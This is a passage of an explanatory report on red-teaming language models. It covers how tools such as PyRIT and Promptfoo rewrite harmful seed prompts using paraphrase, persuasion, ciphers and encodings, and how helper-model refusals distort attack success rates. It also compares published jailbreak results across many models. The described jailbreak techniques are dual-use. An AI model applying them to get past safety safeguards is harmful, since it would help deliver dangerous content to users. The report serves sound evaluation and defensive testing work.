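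Some of the fall from 92 per cent is due to the single attempt and the stricter judging. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret, because Franco used a newer helper model for Fable 5.1, and that helper may have written more persuasive prompts.

### Stacking a rewrite with other converters

In Microsoft's tree example, the paraphrase came before the hyphens, so the helper model had ordinary English to work on. If the hyphens had come first, the model would have received text such as "t-e-l-l m-e h-o-w" to paraphrase. A common word such as "tree" is usually a single token, but "t-r-e-e" splits into several letters and hyphens, so the model has to reassemble the words before it can reword them. A capable helper may manage this but reply in ordinary English, which removes the hyphens the tester wanted. A weaker one may rearrange the fragments or reply with a question about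 what the text means. The hyphen rule can be applied to a paraphrase without this difficulty because it works on any string of characters.

It therefore usually makes sense to apply model-driven rewrites first and character-level rules last. Even then, the rule has to suit the rewritten text. For example, ROT13 shifts only the 26 unaccented letters, so it would leave the É and é in a French translation unchanged.

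The order matters only for some pairs of fixed rules. Applying ROT13 and adding hyphens turns "tree" into "g-e-r-r" in either order, because ROT13 leaves hyphens alone. With Base64 in place of ROT13, the order changes the result. Adding hyphens first gives "dC1yLWUtZQ==", which decodes to "t-r-e-e". Adding them last gives "d-H-J-l-Z-Q-=-=", and the target has to remove the hyphens before decoding.

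One model-driven rewrite can also undo an earlier one. Models tend to make text less persuasive when they paraphrase it, so paraphrasing a persuasive rewrite may weaken it. Errors also carry forward through a stack of rewrites. If the helper model in the tree example had replied "I'm sorry", the next converter would have sent the target "I-'-m s-o-r-r-y".

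## What happens when the helper model refuses, and what do testers use instead?

An instruction to reword a harmful request has to include that request, so a helper model may refuse to rewrite the seed prompts that matter most to the tester. If the converter doesn't detect the refusal, the target model can look safer than it is.

In *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, Selvi (2025) of the security company NCC Group inspected the traffic between PyRIT and the models it calls. Selvi reported that most models would decline to write a message meant to draw out weapon instructions. A provider may also run a content filter in front of the model that blocks the request. A filter usually returns an error, which a program can recognise more easily than a refusal in ordinary text.

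### Four ways a rewrite can fail

An open refusal is the easiest of the four failures to recognise, because in the other three the helper returns text that could pass for a rewritten prompt. The table uses the tree request in place of a harmful one.

| Failure | What the helper might return for "tell me how to cut down a tree" | Likely effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Lowers it |
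| Softened rewrite | "Why do people sometimes remove trees?" | Lowers or raises it, depending on the judge |
| Answer in place of a rewrite | "First clear the ground around the trunk …" | Can raise it |
| Commentary that reveals the test | "Here is a version for your safety test: how do I fell a tree?" | Lowers or raises it, depending on the target |

A target may fully answer a softened rewrite. A judge that compares the answer with the seed prompt records a failed attack because the answer contains no advice on felling trees, while a judge that checks only whether the target answered records a success.

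When a helper model softens a prompt, it can be hard to tell whether it is avoiding the request or using a deliberate tactic. Microsoft's *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)*, a PyRIT guide from March 2026, includes a sample run that aimed to get instructions for a bomb. The helper opened with general remarks about the good and bad uses of chemistry. After two turns, the target had written about ethics and creativity, and PyRIT recorded a failure. That result doesn't show whether the helper was approaching the subject gradually or avoiding it.

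*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure in which the helper model answers the harmful request instead of writing a prompt. The team trained models at Microsoft to write attacks, and the models often began to do this in multi-turn training. The target then receives the harmful answer, and if it repeats or improves the text, a judge may count this as compliance even though the target never received the request. The tester also has a log full of harmful answers, which needs protection even if the target behaved perfectly.

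Commentary from the helper model has a less predictable effect on the test. If the prompt includes "for your safety test", the target may refuse because the phrase suggests an attack, or help because it makes the request look authorised. Neither reply is good evidence of how the target would respond to the same question without the commentary.

### How an undetected refusal becomes a safe result

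Suppose the helper replies to a harmful seed prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The converter expects plain text, so it accepts the apology as the rewrite, and the program sends it to the target as the user's message. The target, which has never seen the seed prompt, replies, "No problem! Is there anything else you need?" The judge compares this reply with the original objective, finds no harmful help and records a failed attack. The summary groups this case with those in which the target refused a harmful request.

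A second converter makes the mistake harder to see. If the stack ends with Base64, the "I'm sorry" at the start of the apology becomes "SSdtIHNvcnJ5", which nobody is likely to notice in a log where every prompt is in Base64.

### What the missing prompts do to the results

Suppose a test starts with 100 harmful seed prompts, and the helper refuses 30 and rewrites the other 70 properly. The target complies with 14 of the 70 rewritten prompts and replies harmlessly to the helper's 30 refusal messages, which it receives as if they were prompts. A program that doesn't detect the refusals divides 14 by 100 and reports an attack success rate of 14 per cent. The rate on valid prompts is 14 out of 70, or 20 per cent.

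In general, if the helper refuses a share r of the seed prompts and the target complies with a share v of the valid ones, then

reported rate = (1 − r) × v

Here the reported rate is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14 per cent. If the supplier updated the helper and it began to refuse 60 of the 100 seed prompts, the reported rate would fall to 8 per cent and the target would appear to have improved, even though v had not changed.

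In one extreme case, Bullwinkel and colleagues used Qwen3.5 9B, a small reasoning model, to attack GPT-4.1 with a single message per request. Training raised its success rate from 0 to 79 per cent on one set of harmful requests and from 0.5 to 71 per cent on another. Some of the rise must be due to better attacks, but the researchers attribute the low starting point to Qwen's refusals. They observed that reasoning models often detect an adversarial task and censor their output. A tester who had used only the untrained helper could have concluded that GPT-4.1 was almost impossible to attack.

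The corrected figure of 20 per cent covers only the 70 seed prompts that the helper rewrote. It applies to the full set only if the target would have complied with rewrites of the other 30 at the same rate. The rate for the full set could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if the target refused all 30, to 44 per cent, if it complied with all of them.

The prompts that remain after the helper model's refusals are probably not typical of the set the tester chose, because a helper is more likely to refuse the most harmful requests. This is selection bias. The next table splits the same 100 seed prompts into two categories and gives two possible sets of results.

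| Category | Seed prompts | Helper refusals | Valid prompts | Compliance in case A | Compliance in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 50 | 0 | 50 | 12 (24%) | 4 (8%) |
| More harmful | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 | 14 (20%) | 14 (20%) |

Both cases produce the same figures of 14 and 20 per cent, but the target in case B is far more dangerous because it complies with half of the more harmful prompts it receives. The tester can correct for the uneven losses by giving each category the weight it had among the seed prompts. The overall rate then becomes 17 per cent in case A and 29 per cent in case B.

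Reweighting assumes that the 20 surviving prompts are typical of their category, but the helper may have refused the most explicit prompts in that category too. Each of the 20 also changes the category's rate by 5 percentage points. If the helper had refused all 50, no calculation could recover the category's rate.

The bias may depend on how closely the helper resembles the target. Two models from the same developer have probably had similar safety training. If the helper refuses the requests that the target would also refuse, the valid prompts will be the ones the target is most likely to answer, and the target's answer rate on them will overstate its rate on the full set.

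Undetected refusals distort the harm gap as well. Suppose the target refuses 50 of the 70 valid prompts and 5 per cent of matched benign prompts. Its refusal rate on valid prompts is 71 per cent, so the harm gap is about 66 percentage points. If the judge counts the replies to the 30 apologies as non-refusals, the refusal rate drops to 50 per cent and the gap to 45 points, so the target looks worse on the harm gap even though it looks better on attack success. If the judge instead counts any unhelpful reply as a refusal, the refusal rate rises to 80 per cent and the gap to 75 points.

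Refusals also distort comparisons between converters. Base64 encoding follows a fixed rule, so it produces a prompt for all 100 seeds. If 17 of these drew compliance, Base64 would seem more effective than the rewrite when the rewrite's rate is calculated over all 100 seeds (14 per cent), but less effective when it is calculated over the 70 valid rewrites (20 per cent). A fair comparison uses only the 70 seeds for which both converters produced a valid prompt.

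### Checking the helper's output

The program should screen each rewrite for refusals before another converter changes it. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" catches many open refusals with little computation. But it misses an apology written with a curly apostrophe unless that version is also on the list, and if the list includes "I can't", it wrongly flags "I can't get this tree down, so how do I fell it?" Phrase matching also works poorly on indirect refusals. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found that it missed most of them in the target models' replies they scored.

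Other simple checks can detect when the helper has answered the request instead of rewriting it. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave zero to any attack prompt whose code blocks, headings or numbered lists showed that the helper was answering the request. This check would miss an answer written in ordinary paragraphs and might reject a genuine prompt that contained a numbered list. An output many times longer than the seed prompt also suggests that the helper answered the request.

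A softened rewrite can't be recognized by its format, so a person or another model has to compare it with the seed prompt. In most cases, it is enough to check whether the text is a request and whether it asks for what the seed prompt asked for. A model making this comparison may also refuse to discuss harmful text, so the program should treat a missing or unexpected answer as unresolved. Microsoft's PyRIT includes converters that pause for a person to review the text. Reading every rewrite would be slow, but a person can read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

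Testers also need the helper's raw reply. PyRIT's results show the original and final prompts, which is enough for a single converter. When several converters run in sequence, the final prompt may be an encoded refusal, and the text from each intermediate step shows where the failure began.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the helper rewrote a prompt. *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, 2025) describes a test of a shopping assistant and prints one prompt from an attack that combined a past-tense rewrite with URL encoding. The printed prompt is an unencoded question about making a weapon, in the present tense. The helper may have returned the question unchanged, or the log may have shown the seed prompt, and the helper's raw reply would show which happened.

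Retrying after a refusal can work, but retries need a limit. Because outputs are sampled, a helper that refuses a seed prompt half the time will refuse three times in a row only one time in eight, so a second or third attempt is often worthwhile. More attempts add nothing if the helper refuses every time. For example, a PyRIT converter that expects JSON may make all ten of its default attempts if the helper refuses in plain text each time. A rewrite obtained by retrying may also be milder than the ones the helper refused to write, so it needs the same screening as a first attempt. Retries also repeat harmful requests, which can put the tester's account at risk. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases.

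Some programs might send the seed prompt unchanged when the helper model refuses. This keeps the number of prompts at 100, but it mixes direct requests with rewrites. Testers should label the unchanged prompts and leave them out of the rewrite's success rate.

The final report should list refusals separately, preferably for each category of harm. In the worked example, it would list 100 seed prompts, 30 helper refusals, 70 valid prompts and 14 cases of compliance (20 per cent of valid prompts). It should also list technical errors separately. Selvi found that the model judging a reply sometimes produced malformed JSON, which caused an error in PyRIT whether or not the attack had succeeded. Counting these errors as failed attacks could hide a weakness.

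A tool's usage figures can't replace this count. Promptfoo records how many model requests it used to generate a set of tests, but the total includes failed requests, and the software treats a polite refusal as a successful request.

### The main alternatives

Checks show how many prompts the helper model failed to produce, but to get the missing prompts, the tester needs a different helper model or a method that doesn't use one.

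| Option | Rewriting quality | Privacy | Misuse risk | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less restricted open-weight model | Varies widely | Good if the tester runs it | High | Low once the tester has a copy |
| Hosted adversarial model | Depends on the supplier's training and updates | The supplier receives the text | Lower, because the supplier controls access | High |
| Model trained for red teaming | Strong attacks, sometimes with little variety | Depends on who runs it | High | High, unless the tester trains one |
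| Machine translation | Good for common languages, but few kinds of change | Good if the tester runs it | Low | Low if the tester runs it |
| Prompts written in advance | Depends on the writers | Good | Low to moderate | Low |

### Less restricted open-weight models

Some open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run a copy, refuse less often than the main commercial models. When Selvi wrote in January 2025, PyRIT's documentation advised testers to use only "uncensored" models as the helper. The March 2026 guide is less specific. It calls for a helper without "serious content moderation" or other safety filtering, and adds that success depends on the model. Its example uses an OpenAI endpoint, so a mainstream provider can work for at least some requests.

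Testers who use PyRIT supply their own helper model and connect it separately from the target, so they can easily replace a helper that refuses too often.

Privacy is the strongest argument for running a model locally. In the attack loop that Selvi examined, PyRIT sent the helper the whole conversation with the target at every turn, so an outside provider would receive the target's replies as well as the seed prompts. Those replies might contain confidential details of an unreleased product. A local model keeps all of this on the tester's machines, but an open-weight model run by another company does not.

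A local model that will reword any harmful request could be misused, because it may also answer the request and no supplier monitors it. The tester has to limit who can use the model and what it connects to, and protect its logs. But a supplier also can't change or withdraw a local copy halfway through a series of tests.

A model that never refuses isn't necessarily a good helper. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ordinary models, models with their refusals removed, and models they had trained to attack. For three versions of Qwen2.5 14B, they reported the percentage of attacks on GPT-4.1 that succeeded, using HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

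| Version of the helper | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with an attack instruction | 33.0 | 60.0 |
| Refusals removed | 25.5 | 55.0 |
| Trained for red teaming | 79.5 | 91.0 |

In this comparison, the model with its refusals removed did no better than the ordinary model. A refusal-free version of Llama 3.1 8B did even worse, at about 14 per cent with or without extra turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a model also has to learn how to exploit a target's weaknesses, though they tested only fairly small models.

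These helpers had to devise attacks, which is harder than rewording a sentence. To put the tree request in the past tense, a helper only has to follow the instruction and keep the meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo was good enough for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewrites, so a modest open-weight model that seldom refuses may also work for simple changes if someone checks its output.

### Hosted adversarial models

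A supplier can instead run a less restricted model itself and let customers use it only for testing. Microsoft does this in its AI Red Teaming Agent, which is in public preview. The service combines PyRIT's converters with a specially trained adversarial model, a judge and a set of seed prompts. Fox says Microsoft keeps the model inside a project on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, so that nobody can use it for other purposes.

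According to Microsoft's transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations, a GPT-4o model with extra training generates the attacks, and another GPT-4o model labels the results. Microsoft restricts the service to evaluating content risks and jailbreak weaknesses in the customer's own application. It also advises customers to have people review the results, because the labels can be wrong.

The controls reduce the risk of misuse but also limit what a tester can do. The agent's documentation covers four categories of harm: hateful or unfair content, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A tester concerned about fraud would need other seed prompts. According to the transparency note, the service offers limited customisation, allows no plug-ins and is recommended mainly for English.

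Of the 24 attack strategies Microsoft lists for the agent, 19 make fixed changes to the text, such as Base64, Morse code and look-alike characters, and don't need a helper model. Tense is the only listed converter that uses a model to reword a single prompt, although the multi-turn attacks also use a model to write messages. A tester who wants paraphrases, persuasion or changes of tone has to use PyRIT directly and supply a helper model.

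The hosted version can test only targets on Microsoft's platform (Foundry deployments, Azure OpenAI deployments and Foundry agents), and the user needs a particular access role, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. The local version is more flexible. Fox used it to test an application with models running through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models.

Promptfoo also offers a hosted service that generates test prompts and recommends it for the best results. Testers can choose a different model, but Promptfoo warns that most models generally produce poor results when prompts are generated locally. Its configuration page lists GPT-5 as the default attack model but elsewhere recommends "a state-of-the-art model such as GPT 4.1", which is older, so part of that advice is out of date. If testers don't have an OpenAI key, their requests automatically go through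 Promptfoo's servers.

The simplest strategies avoid this dependence. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* classes Base64, ROT13 and similar changes as static, meaning they don't need an attacker model. Of the 15 strategies it lists as dynamic or multi-turn, ten use the hosted service in the Community edition, including both that Promptfoo recommends for most users. Promptfoo says testers can substitute their own models only for parts that don't need remote generation, and that the usage limits apply either way.

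Promptfoo excludes prompts and model replies from its telemetry, the data it collects about how people use the software. However, its separate hosted service also grades results and has to receive the text it grades. Testers with confidential material should check both. One setting turns off remote generation, and another disables telemetry.

Changing the helper in Promptfoo can also change the judge, because one setting controls both by default. Suppose a tester switches to a less restricted model and the attack success rate rises from 14 to 20 per cent. The new helper may have refused less often, or the new judge may have counted more of the target's replies as successful attacks. Regrading the old replies with the new judge would separate the two effects.

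In its developer guide *Red teaming*, OpenAI directs developers to Promptfoo for open-source testing and offers enterprise customers a managed service. Customers may submit only systems and code that they own or have express permission to test. As with Microsoft's agent, access depends on the supplier's approval as well as the tester's needs.

### Models trained for red teaming

A model trained for red teaming avoids both refusals and poor results, because its training rewards it for attempting the task and for doing it well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for this work and uses to test and strengthen its own models.

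Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained attacker models also worked on targets not used in training. The best one succeeded on 82 to 93 per cent of requests against three other models. This is useful to a tester with several targets, but makes the attacker model dangerous if somebody steals or misuses it. Few organisations can train such a model, and those that rely on another developer's version need that developer's permission.

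A trained attacker can also have a high success rate but poor coverage. During training, the attackers settled on a few approaches, and attempts to restore variety did little. A target could resist those approaches and still fail on a paraphrase or change of tone that the attacker never tried. A trained attacker therefore can't replace a planned set of different rewrites.

### Making prompts without a helper that can refuse

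Machine-translation systems don't refuse harmful sentences, so they leave no gaps in the most harmful categories of test prompts. They can paraphrase a prompt by translating it into another language and back. For example, "tell me how to cut down a tree" might come back from German as "tell me how to fell a tree". Zhou and colleagues used machine translation for most of their prompts because a helper model that refused some of them would have biased the selection.

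A translation system can make fewer kinds of change than a language model. It can't add an expert's opinion or make the speaker sound angry. Its errors can also alter the request, and when several converters use the same system, their results are less independent because they may share those errors. Misuse is less of a concern because the system adds no advice of its own. A cloud translation service still receives every seed prompt, so confidential tests need a local one.

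Testers can prepare prompts in advance so that the test run doesn't need the helper model. They can write the prompts themselves or correct a model's drafts. If the model refuses to draft a prompt, somebody sees the gap and fills it before testing begins. Every target then receives the same wording, and a change in the helper can't affect the comparison. Promptfoo can load such prompts from a spreadsheet or a public dataset.

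The disadvantage is the work involved, including the strain of writing and reading harmful material. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because developers may train new models on public test prompts, and a target may then refuse the familiar wording but still answer a new paraphrase. Testers can keep part of the set private and replace it from time to time, but attackers could use a collection of effective harmful prompts, so it needs the same access controls as the test logs.

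## Which kind draws more unsafe answers?

In most published comparisons, rewrites by a language model draw more unsafe answers than fixed encodings. Persuasive rewrites account for much of the difference, while many style changes have little effect. Some target models answer prompts in cipher more readily than prompts in plain English, so the result also depends on the target.

### SORRY-Bench

In an early study, *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of rewriting on the same requests. They assembled 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all phrased as instructions, and rewrote each one in 20 ways. GPT-4 wrote 11 of the versions (six writing styles and five persuasion techniques), fixed rules produced four encodings, and Google Translate produced five translations. The team tested the rewritten prompts on eight models.

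The table covers 14 of the 20 changes. It gives the rise or fall in compliance in percentage points, with each model's compliance on the unchanged requests in brackets.

| Change | Made by | GPT-4o (30%) | Llama 3 70B (35%) | Mistral 7B (67%) | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | GPT-4 | +65 | +45 | +22 | +22 to +66 |
| Logical appeal | GPT-4 | +60 | +43 | +13 | +11 to +67 |
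| Evidence-based persuasion | GPT-4 | +52 | +27 | +5 | 0 to +52 |
| Technical terms | GPT-4 | +19 | +10 | +16 | +8 to +19 |
| Role play | GPT-4 | +5 | +8 | +30 | −4 to +30 |
| Slang | GPT-4 | +12 | +9 | −11 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | GPT-4 | +5 | +1 | +2 | −2 to +12 |
| Question | GPT-4 | +2 | −1 | −13 | −13 to +2 |
| Caesar cipher | Fixed rule | +16 | −33 | −67 | −67 to +16 |
| ASCII codes | Fixed rule | +12 | −32 | −67 | −68 to +12 |
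| Morse code | Fixed rule | −20 | −35 | −65 | −68 to −16 |
| Atbash | Fixed rule | −30 | −35 | −67 | −68 to −16 |
| French | Google Translate | +2 | +8 | +7 | −1 to +8 |
| Marathi | Google Translate | 0 | +22 | −28 | −28 to +60 |

Persuasion had by far the largest effect. The five persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 percentage points, to as much as 95 per cent. In all eight models, every persuasion technique drew more compliance than every encoding. The rises were smaller for Mistral 7B and OpenChat 3.5, partly because these models already complied with about two-thirds of the unchanged requests. The paper's text describes all five techniques as effective, but its table shows one exception, evidence-based persuasion, which made no difference to OpenChat.

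On seven of the eight models, the encodings cut compliance to 5 per cent or less, which Xie and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' failure to understand or carry out the encoded requests. On GPT-4o, Morse code cut compliance to 10 per cent and Atbash cut it to zero, but ASCII codes raised it by 12 points. The Caesar cipher raised it by 16 points, more than five of the six writing styles did.

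The writing styles had smaller and less consistent effects. Technical terms raised compliance in every model, but role play raised it by 30 percentage points in Mistral 7B and lowered it by 4 in Llama 3 8B. Turning the instruction into a question lowered compliance in six of the eight models. With 440 prompts, a rate near 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

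Some styles may be much more effective than the six in this test. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that used a standard instruction to turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse. The attack success rate rose sharply in every model family tested.

SORRY-Bench trained a small model on human labels to judge the replies. On held-out replies, it correctly identified 91 per cent of refusals and 93 per cent of compliant answers. Errors of that size could hide or create a small effect, but not produce a rise of 50 points.

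The paper describes how GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases but doesn't mention refusals or other failures. Each change has a full set of 440 prompts, so if GPT-4 refused to write any, the team must have replaced the refusals or left them in. They can't have left many in the misrepresentation set. The judge compared each reply with the original request, and GPT-4o complied in 95 per cent of cases, which would be very unlikely if many prompts had contained only an apology.

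### The same changes on recent models

The pattern from 2024 also appears in recent Claude models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran all 20 SORRY-Bench prompt changes on 17 systems. These are the compliance rates for two of those systems, in per cent.

| Target | Unchanged | Writing styles | Persuasion | Ciphers | Translations |
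|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

Persuasion raised compliance by about 25 points in both models, roughly half its effect on GPT-4o in 2024. The writing styles had little effect on compliance, and the translations made both models less likely to comply.

The cipher figures, including the 0.8 per cent, may be too low because the test can miss harmful answers. The target is asked to reply in the same cipher, and the program decodes the reply before judging it. If the target answers in plain English instead, decoding garbles the answer, and the judge counts it as a failure to comply.

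Franco's 2026 test also tried persuasive rewrites on Claude Opus 4.8, but only 3.00 per cent succeeded, compared with 47.9 per cent here. The requests differed, and Franco's judging was stricter. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal, medical and financial advice, which many developers allow, and Opus 4.8 complied with nearly a quarter of the set without any rewriting. The gap between the two results is larger than the effect of persuasion in either Claude model, so a persuasion rate from one study can't be compared with a Base64 rate from another.

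### Mathematical rewrites by a model and by a rule

Persuasive prompts and ciphers differ in almost every way, so comparing them reveals little about how much the helper model adds. A closer comparison uses similar disguises for model-written and rule-based prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, disguised harmful requests as mathematics in six ways. In three, a helper model turned the request into a new mathematical problem. In the other three, a fixed rule split the original text into parts of an equation or scattered symbols through it, leaving the words readable.

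On 159 HarmBench requests, the model-driven versions succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time on average and the rule-based versions 11.0 per cent. The unchanged requests succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time, so the rules added almost nothing.

These averages cover different targets. The researchers tried the model-driven versions on eight models but the rule-based ones on only four. Restricting both to the four models they share gives this comparison:

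| Target | Unchanged | Rule-based, average of three | Model-driven, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 22.9 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 1.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 10.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| Average | 8.0 | 11.0 | 56.2 |

The gap grows from 35 to 45 points because the other four models included GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which better resisted prompts rewritten by a language model. The fixed rules nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o mini but cut it by more than half on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

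Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita conclude that the helper's deep rewriting matters more than the mathematical notation. They also acknowledge that the two groups of prompts differed in length, complexity and formatting, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. The instructions also differed, because the target had to solve the model-written problems and illustrate them with practical examples, but only had to decode and answer the rule-based prompts. Some of the 45-point gap may come from the request for examples. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions.

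### Microsoft's scan of a shopping assistant

In August 2025, Fox scanned a whole application, a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor-equipment store. No attacks succeeded with GPT-4o mini behind Microsoft's content filter, and 2 per cent succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B. Fox also tried Hermes 3 3B, a small model described as "neutrally-aligned", which suggested that it would be easier to attack. With that model, 7 of 56 attacks succeeded.

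Microsoft sorts its attack strategies into three levels by how much the attacker needs, not by how dangerous the result is. Microsoft's *Foundry Scenarios*, a page of PyRIT's documentation, shows that the strategies in each level have changed since the scan.

| Level | In the August 2025 scan | In the later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Simple changes to the text, such as Morse code or URL encoding | Twenty strategies, mostly encodings |
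| Moderate | Changes that need a resource such as a language model; tense was the only one | Tense |
| Difficult | A moderate change followed by an easy one | Four multi-turn or search attacks |

A "difficult" success rate from 2025 therefore describes a stack of two converters, while a later one describes attack loops.

For Hermes, the easy attacks succeeded in 2 of 24 cases (8.3 per cent), tense in 2 of 16 (12.5 per cent), and tense followed by URL encoding in 3 of 16 (18.75 per cent). The rates rise in the expected order, but the samples are too small to establish a difference. With x successes in n attempts and p = x/n, a standard approximation (the Wilson interval) gives a 95 per cent range for the underlying rate:

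(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Attack | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 2% to 26% |
| Tense | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 3.5% to 36% |
| Tense and URL encoding | 3 of 16 | 18.75% | 7% to 43% |

The three intervals overlap over most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, but a direct comparison of the easy and difficult attacks doesn't show a clear one either. Together, they succeeded five times in 40 attempts. If the type of attack made no difference, three or more of the five successes would fall among the 16 difficult attempts by chance about 31 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 165 prompts of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 8.3 and 18.75 per cent.

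One of the three successes on difficult questions is also doubtful. Asked about making a weapon, the assistant recommended a satellite navigation device but said it was unsuitable for the purpose. Fox accepts that this doesn't exactly answer the question, but the judge counted it because the assistant tried to help. Without this success, the stack has 2 successes in 16, the same as changing the tense alone.

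The choice of attacks and requests affected the result too. Fox picked tense and URL encoding for the stack because they had done best in earlier scans. Five of the seven successes came from the 16 attacks about self-harm, so the subject of the request may have mattered more than the converter. The agent also sends the questions unchanged, but Fox gives no separate success rate for the unchanged questions, so the published figures don't show whether any converter did better than using none.

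### Promptfoo's estimates

Promptfoo gives testers a rough guide to what each strategy adds. Its figures are increases in the attack success rate, not success rates.

| Promptfoo's group | Examples | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Base64, ROT13, Morse code, look-alike characters | 20–30% |
| Static, weakest | Joining words in "camelCase", hiding text in an emoji | 0–5% |
| Dynamic, most of the simpler methods | Academic framing, mathematical rewriting | 40–60% |
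| Dynamic, with repeated refinement | Iterative and tree-based attacks, an agent that learns from past attempts | 60–90% |

These figures are a supplier's estimates. Eleven of the static strategies, including audio, Pig Latin and ready-made jailbreak templates, have the same range of 20–30 per cent, so the ranges look more like rules of thumb than separate measurements. The estimates also conflict with SORRY-Bench, where Morse code lowered compliance in all eight models.

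The static and dynamic groups don't match the two kinds of converter. Promptfoo describes its dynamic strategies as refining a prompt through repeated calls to both the attacker model and the target. This makes them attack loops, so some of the estimated increase may come from extra attempts rather than better wording.

Other testers use "static" and "dynamic" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI, classes a single rewrite by a language model as static if the model never sees the target's reply. It reserves "dynamic" for methods that search against a live target. A past-tense rewrite is static by this definition, so a reader who takes "static" to mean "rule-based" would misread the report's results.

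### Where fixed rules do well

Encodings can draw many unsafe answers from a target that has learned to read them. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, 2026) tested a cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. GPT-4.1 mini couldn't use it at first, and scored zero on both ordinary test questions and harmful requests.

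The team then gave two other models examples of the cipher in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash answered ordinary questions in the cipher almost as well as in English, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.3 to 43.0 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0 to 12 per cent. Each test used 100 harmful requests, so the rise for Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

After Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on the cipher, the model gave unsafe answers to 74.3 per cent of the encoded requests and 13.3 per cent of the plain ones. However, the training data included some encoded harmful examples, so this result is weaker evidence of how an ordinary deployed model would behave.

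Experienced attackers still use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most from skilled red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen disguise both the request and the answer with a cipher that can be constructed without a language model. The researchers chose these attacks for their study, so the count is not a success rate, and many of the attacks combine a cipher with other techniques. They do show that a fixed procedure can deliver a serious attack when an expert designs it. A testing tool's standard converters may miss the weaknesses these attacks exploit if they are run one at a time on default settings.

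The target can matter more than either kind of converter. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 random combinations of techniques, including encodings, translation and role play, and an expert red-teamer chose another 500. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Target, July 2026 | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
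|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The main results don't separate model-driven rewrites from fixed rules. The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of reliable attacks on two targets and none on the other two. That gap is larger than most of the differences between converters. The expert's choices also did far better than random ones, so a technique's weak result may partly reflect a poor choice of what to combine it with.

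Because results vary so much by technique, the mix of prompts can determine a test's overall score. In SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o complied with 90 per cent of the logical appeals and none of the Atbash prompts. A test with 90 Atbash prompts and 10 logical appeals would give GPT-4o an attack success rate of 9 per cent, and the reverse mix would give 81 per cent. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that an unbalanced choice of attacks produces misleading estimates. They recommend measuring each target on the unchanged prompts first, then reporting results separately for each mechanism.

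Taken at face value, the figures show that persuasive rewrites succeed more often than standard encodings when each gets one attempt. But a Caesar cipher did better against GPT-4o than most changes of style, so the figures don't support a general rule that a helper model beats a fixed procedure. Average rates also don't show whether the two kinds succeed on the same requests. An encoding that succeeds on only 5 per cent of requests is still useful if the target refuses those requests in every other form.

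## What does a refusal of an encoded prompt show?

A target may refuse an encoded harmful request because it recognised the harm, because it couldn't read the text, or because it refuses nearly anything written in that form. Testers can't tell these explanations apart by sending only harmful prompts, because each one produces a high refusal rate.

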